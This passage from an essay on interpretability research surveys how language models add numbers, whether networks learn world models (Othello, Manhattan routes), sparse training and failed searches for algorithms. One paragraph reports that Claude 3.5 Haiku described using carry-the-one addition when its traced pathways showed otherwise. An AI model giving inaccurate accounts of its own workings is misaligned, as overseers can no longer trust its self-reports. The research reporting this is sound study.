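4. Units in layers 19 to 27 read the answer from this helix.

They tested the helix by replacing a number's real activations with fitted values. The real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34 points, and the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. They also fitted a formula to the inputs of GPT-J's most important units. The formula's values gave roughly 75 per cent of the performance that the actual inputs gave.

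However, they could not isolate the calculation in step 3. They suspect that the units use trigonometric identities, but the evidence shows only that two helices go in and a third comes out. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. GPT-J, which they analysed in most detail, got only 80.5 per cent of the sums right, so if it follows this method, it does so unreliably.

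### How Claude adds and how it explains adding

Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does individual sums. They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy whose activations are easier to interpret, and mapped which features influence which others. For 36 + 59, they found two main pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9, and looks up that such a sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

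The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicts the publication year of a journal volume by adding the volume number to the founding year. In one such case, replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found the same two pathways as before and no sign of a carried digit. They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and that its explanations are based on those that people write. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about the algorithm in its weights.

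### One method or several

The table compares what each of these investigations explained. The percentages measure different things, so they cannot show which account is best.

| Account | Models | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many partial rules (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | switch off the units that match a rule | rules fit 91% of the main units; the circuit keeps 96% of performance |
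| Helices (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | replace activations with fitted formulas | formulas give about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's main units |
| Parallel pathways (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | trace and swap features on single problems | no overall figure for arithmetic |

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, on any subject.

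The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even results follows a partial rule, and its response also depends on the dial of 2. A unit that responds most to results from 150 to 180 depends on the result's approximate size. Claude's two pathways combine the same kinds of information, a rough size and an exact last digit. Researchers can therefore describe the same units as rules or as parts of a helix, much as they described the networks that combine rearrangements using cosets or matrices.

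The disagreement is about whether the rules form a compact method that covers every case. The last-digit table needs only 100 entries, and together with a good enough estimate of the answer's size, it gives the right answer to any sum. That is an algorithm, though not the one children learn. If instead the units cover some combinations of numbers well and others badly, with no common scheme, the model has a large collection of heuristics. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified account of how language models do arithmetic is still an open problem.

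### The same adder for months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far for a general method. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. They had expected it to count around a circle of 12, because it represents the months in a circle.

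They tested this by moving the intermediate sum from one question to another. When they took it from "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved a sum from a months question into an addition problem, the model gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. If the answer to the months question was March, the sum could come out as 3 or 15, depending on the question, so the model had not yet discarded the extra 12 at this point.

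The same 28 units in layer 18 add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They make up about 0.2 per cent of the layer's feed-forward units and fall into groups, each of which calculates the sum's remainder after division by a different number, such as 2, 5 or 10. These divisors suit decimal numbers rather than the 12 months or seven weekdays. So at least in this layer, units that might look like separate heuristics are parts of a common method.

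*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a circuit gives us reason to trust the model on additions it has not seen, as long as the circuit keeps controlling the answer. The answer can still be wrong when the circuit is reliable, because the parts of the model that use its result may be less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B gets only 82 per cent of the questions about months right, even for offsets of up to a year. On questions it answered wrongly, such as the month 20 months after October, the transplanted sum was still correct in 63 per cent of interventions. In the October example, the model added 20 and 10 correctly but failed to turn 30 into June.

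*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports a similar result for different ways of writing a problem. In three Llama 3 models, many of the most important units were the same for symbols, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, the researchers copied the shared units' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the addition and subtraction errors. Both runs used the same numbers, so the copied activations may have carried the answer. The result shows that the shared units can deliver an answer in any of the formats, but it is weaker evidence that the failed run was using the same method.

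### Dials without a calculation

Repeating patterns in a network's activations can also mislead researchers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in many kinds of language model, and found signs of them in every one. They also found them in a count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no model. People write round numbers more often than others, which is enough to produce a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers.

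Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer and an LSTM of about 300 million weights on the same text. The LSTM had a stronger repeating pattern, but a simple classifier could not use its activations to tell which numbers were even or which ended in the same digit, while it could do so easily with the transformer's. In the LSTM, the average position of numbers ending in 3 differed from that of numbers ending in 4, but both groups were so spread out that they overlapped. Fu and colleagues prove that a repeating pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a simple classifier to separate such groups.

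So the pattern alone is little evidence of a method for adding. The helix account is less open to this objection than most accounts, because Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the activations and measured the effect on the answers.

The dials also seem to matter less in one newer model, Google's Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts text and images. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, October 2026) reports 22 directions in the model's activations that largely control the answer. Swapping the values along them between two problems replaced one complete answer with the other in 69 to 86 per cent of cases. The 11 directions that best matched the dials had only 23 per cent of this effect, compared with 84 per cent for 11 such directions in Llama3.1-8B.

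One possible reason is that Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama writes any number up to 999 as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark had predicted that models with single-digit tokens would need a different method. Gemma appears to work out the whole result before writing the first digit. Juan and colleagues took pairs of results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the directions that do not directly affect the next digit. The model still wrote the shared first digit, but in 77.6 per cent of cases it followed it with the other number's second digit.

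Gemma also represents numbers from images differently from numbers in text, though the two representations are closely related. Swapping values along the directions found for text had about half the usual effect on images or less, and the average for transfer from text to images and from images to text was 53.2 per cent. A rotation and a change of scale raised this average to 91.4 per cent, which is good evidence that the model has a common representation of the result. This doesn't show how the model calculates the result, because all these directions come from a late layer, just before the model writes its answer.

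### Othello boards and local rules

The same question arises about how networks represent the world that produced their training data. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They gave it no board or rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly when trained on randomly generated games. They could read from its activations which squares were empty and which player's discs were on the others. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match.

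Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in 2023 that a linear map is enough to read the board if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. A linear map is less likely to have learned to compute the board itself, so the network seemed to track the state of the game, as a finite-state machine would.

A year later, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors looked at how individual units in this network update the board, and concluded that the network had learned a bag of heuristics. A typical rule might be that if someone has just played on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, certain discs in that row now belong to that player. Each rule covers only a small part of the board.

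These two descriptions are compatible, because the network tracks the board by applying the local rules. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. Checking this for every square that starts empty, every direction and every possible length of line takes only 960 rules. For a known board, these rules find every legal move and no illegal ones, so together they are an exact algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics can be sufficient for a board game but are unlikely to be sufficient for arithmetic, where the numbers have no limit.

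### Do the model's states agree with the real ones?

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) developed a test for world models that does not require looking inside the network. They first show that predicting legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model. On a Connect Four board 1,000 squares high, for instance, a player can drop a disc into almost any column at almost any time. A model that picks columns at random will therefore nearly always produce a legal move, even though it represents nothing about the game.

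The tests use Myhill and Nerode's rule for when two histories can share a state. If two routes lead to the same street corner, the model should allow the same directions afterwards. If they lead to different corners, it should allow some directions after one route that it rejects after the other.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always predicted a possible turn, and the researchers could usually read the current intersection from the activations. But the model trained on shortest routes treated two routes to the same corner as equivalent only about a tenth of the time. The map the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

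This had practical consequences. When the researchers forced the shortest-route model to take an unexpected turn at about one step in a hundred, the share of its routes that were valid fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A model trained on random walks through the city did much better, and it passed nearly all the tests of whether it could tell different corners apart. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games did far better than one trained on championship games. The training data therefore matter a great deal, since efficient routes rarely include examples of what happens after a wrong turn.

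In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues tested whether a model applies what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were very accurate, so they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. These force predictions implied strange laws that changed with the sample of solar systems, although a model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have done this task easily. Their Othello networks often treated different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, as if the networks had kept only the information needed for the next prediction.

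Like Morrison's proposal about learning speed, this test does not directly show what the original network was computing, because further training changes the network. But it does test whether the network has something general that it can reuse. Networks can pass similar tests in other areas. Llama, for example, uses its 28 adding units for both plain sums and questions about months, although that test involved no further training.

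### Training with most weights at zero

If ordinary training tangles methods together, a different kind of training might separate them. Leo Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit could interact with only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average activation. When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Some were small enough to read completely. For example, in the circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention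 head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested. Its attention averages over the text so far, so an opening bracket has less influence in a long list than in a short one. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would cause mistakes, and confirmed that they did. They could not have predicted this from a two-state description of the task, with one state for flat lists and one for nested lists.

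At a given size, a sparser model, meaning one with fewer nonzero weights, predicts text less well. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves the tradeoff between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of equal ability. The largest language models have many billions of weights, so nobody can yet replace them with sparse ones.

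These results show that training can find readable methods for some language tasks if we restrict the network enough. They do not show that an ordinary network contains the same methods in a form that is harder to read. A network that can use all its weights may solve the task differently. A much smaller change in architecture was enough to switch transformers between the clock and pizza algorithms.

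### The same picture from different networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training may not find well-organised methods. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked and the site produced random variations for others to choose from. The others had the same architecture but were trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

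The networks produced nearly identical pictures in different ways. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without altering the rest of the face. The same units produced the skull's left and right sides, so it stayed symmetrical when weights changed. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several parts at once, and the network had in effect learned the two sides separately. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation fractured and entangled, and suggest that large models may have the same problem.

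The experiment shows two networks computing the same function in different ways, but the comparison favours Picbreeder. Over many generations, people chose pictures that led to interesting new ones, which rewards networks whose parts can vary separately. The trained network only had to match one picture. A language model has to handle an enormous range of texts with a limited number of weights, which encourages the reuse of parts. Llama's shared adder is evidence that this sometimes happens. Llama also represents the months differently for storage and for addition, which suggests some duplication, but nobody has measured how common fractured methods are in large models.

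### When a search finds nothing

Most attempts to explain large models leave much unexplained, and researchers disagree about what this implies. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording addressed a similar problem in neuroscience by studying the MOS 6502, a microprocessor found in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then applied standard neuroscience tools to it.

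The researchers switched off one transistor at a time, for instance, and found some that were necessary for one game but not for the others. Each transistor belongs to a basic component, such as one that adds two bits, and that component may happen to matter for only one game during the few seconds of the test. The usual reasoning would label some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", even though no transistor is specific to that game. The researchers also measured how transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the screen and looked for patterns across the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, but could not work out from it how the chip was organised, let alone what programs it was running.

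Furman uses this study to defend his thesis that training searches for programs. The chip runs a program, so failing to find one with unsuitable tools does not prove that none exists. The steps of a game do not correspond to single transistors, and a network's steps may likewise not correspond to single units. He thinks the small networks that researchers have decoded are unusually easy to read, but that other networks may also contain programs.

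The comparison rebuts one bad argument against his thesis but adds no evidence for it. We know that the chip runs a program because people designed the chip and wrote the games, but we have no such knowledge about a trained network. Researchers also now have better tools than removing one part at a time. They can swap any combination of activations in a neural network and test precise predictions about the result.

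A failed search is evidence against a readable program, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find one. Suppose we give a network a 50 per cent chance of containing a readable program, and our method never reports one that isn't there. If the method would find an existing program 90 per cent of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. If it would find one only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. Furman is right that failures with weak tools count for little. But if every failure is blamed on the tools, no search could count against the thesis that the program exists, and the thesis needs support from other tests.

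Researchers have proposed several ways to interpret a tool's failure to find an algorithm in a network. One is to measure how often the tool succeeds on networks known to contain a particular algorithm. Tracr, which compiles programs into transformers, produces unusually tidy weights, so Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow known algorithms while keeping their weights closer to those of ordinary networks. If a tool works well on these transformers, its failure on a similar network is stronger evidence that the algorithm is absent. Researchers cannot yet use this method to measure the success rate on large language models, because nobody has a large model that was trained on ordinary text and whose algorithms are known in advance.

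Another approach is to predict behaviour before testing it. Hattie Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about short RASP-L programs predicts behaviour on longer inputs, and Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to make a prediction that they then tested. Jason Gross and colleagues' proofs of accuracy set a stricter standard, but so far they have worked only for very small networks.

Vafa's tests can provide evidence against the claim that a model learned a particular program. The shortest-route model failed to treat equivalent routes alike, so it did not learn the map of Manhattan that a finite-state machine would use. A defender of Furman's thesis could reply that the model learned some other program, perhaps one that is simpler for a transformer. To make that reply testable, the defender would have to specify the program and predict where it would fail.
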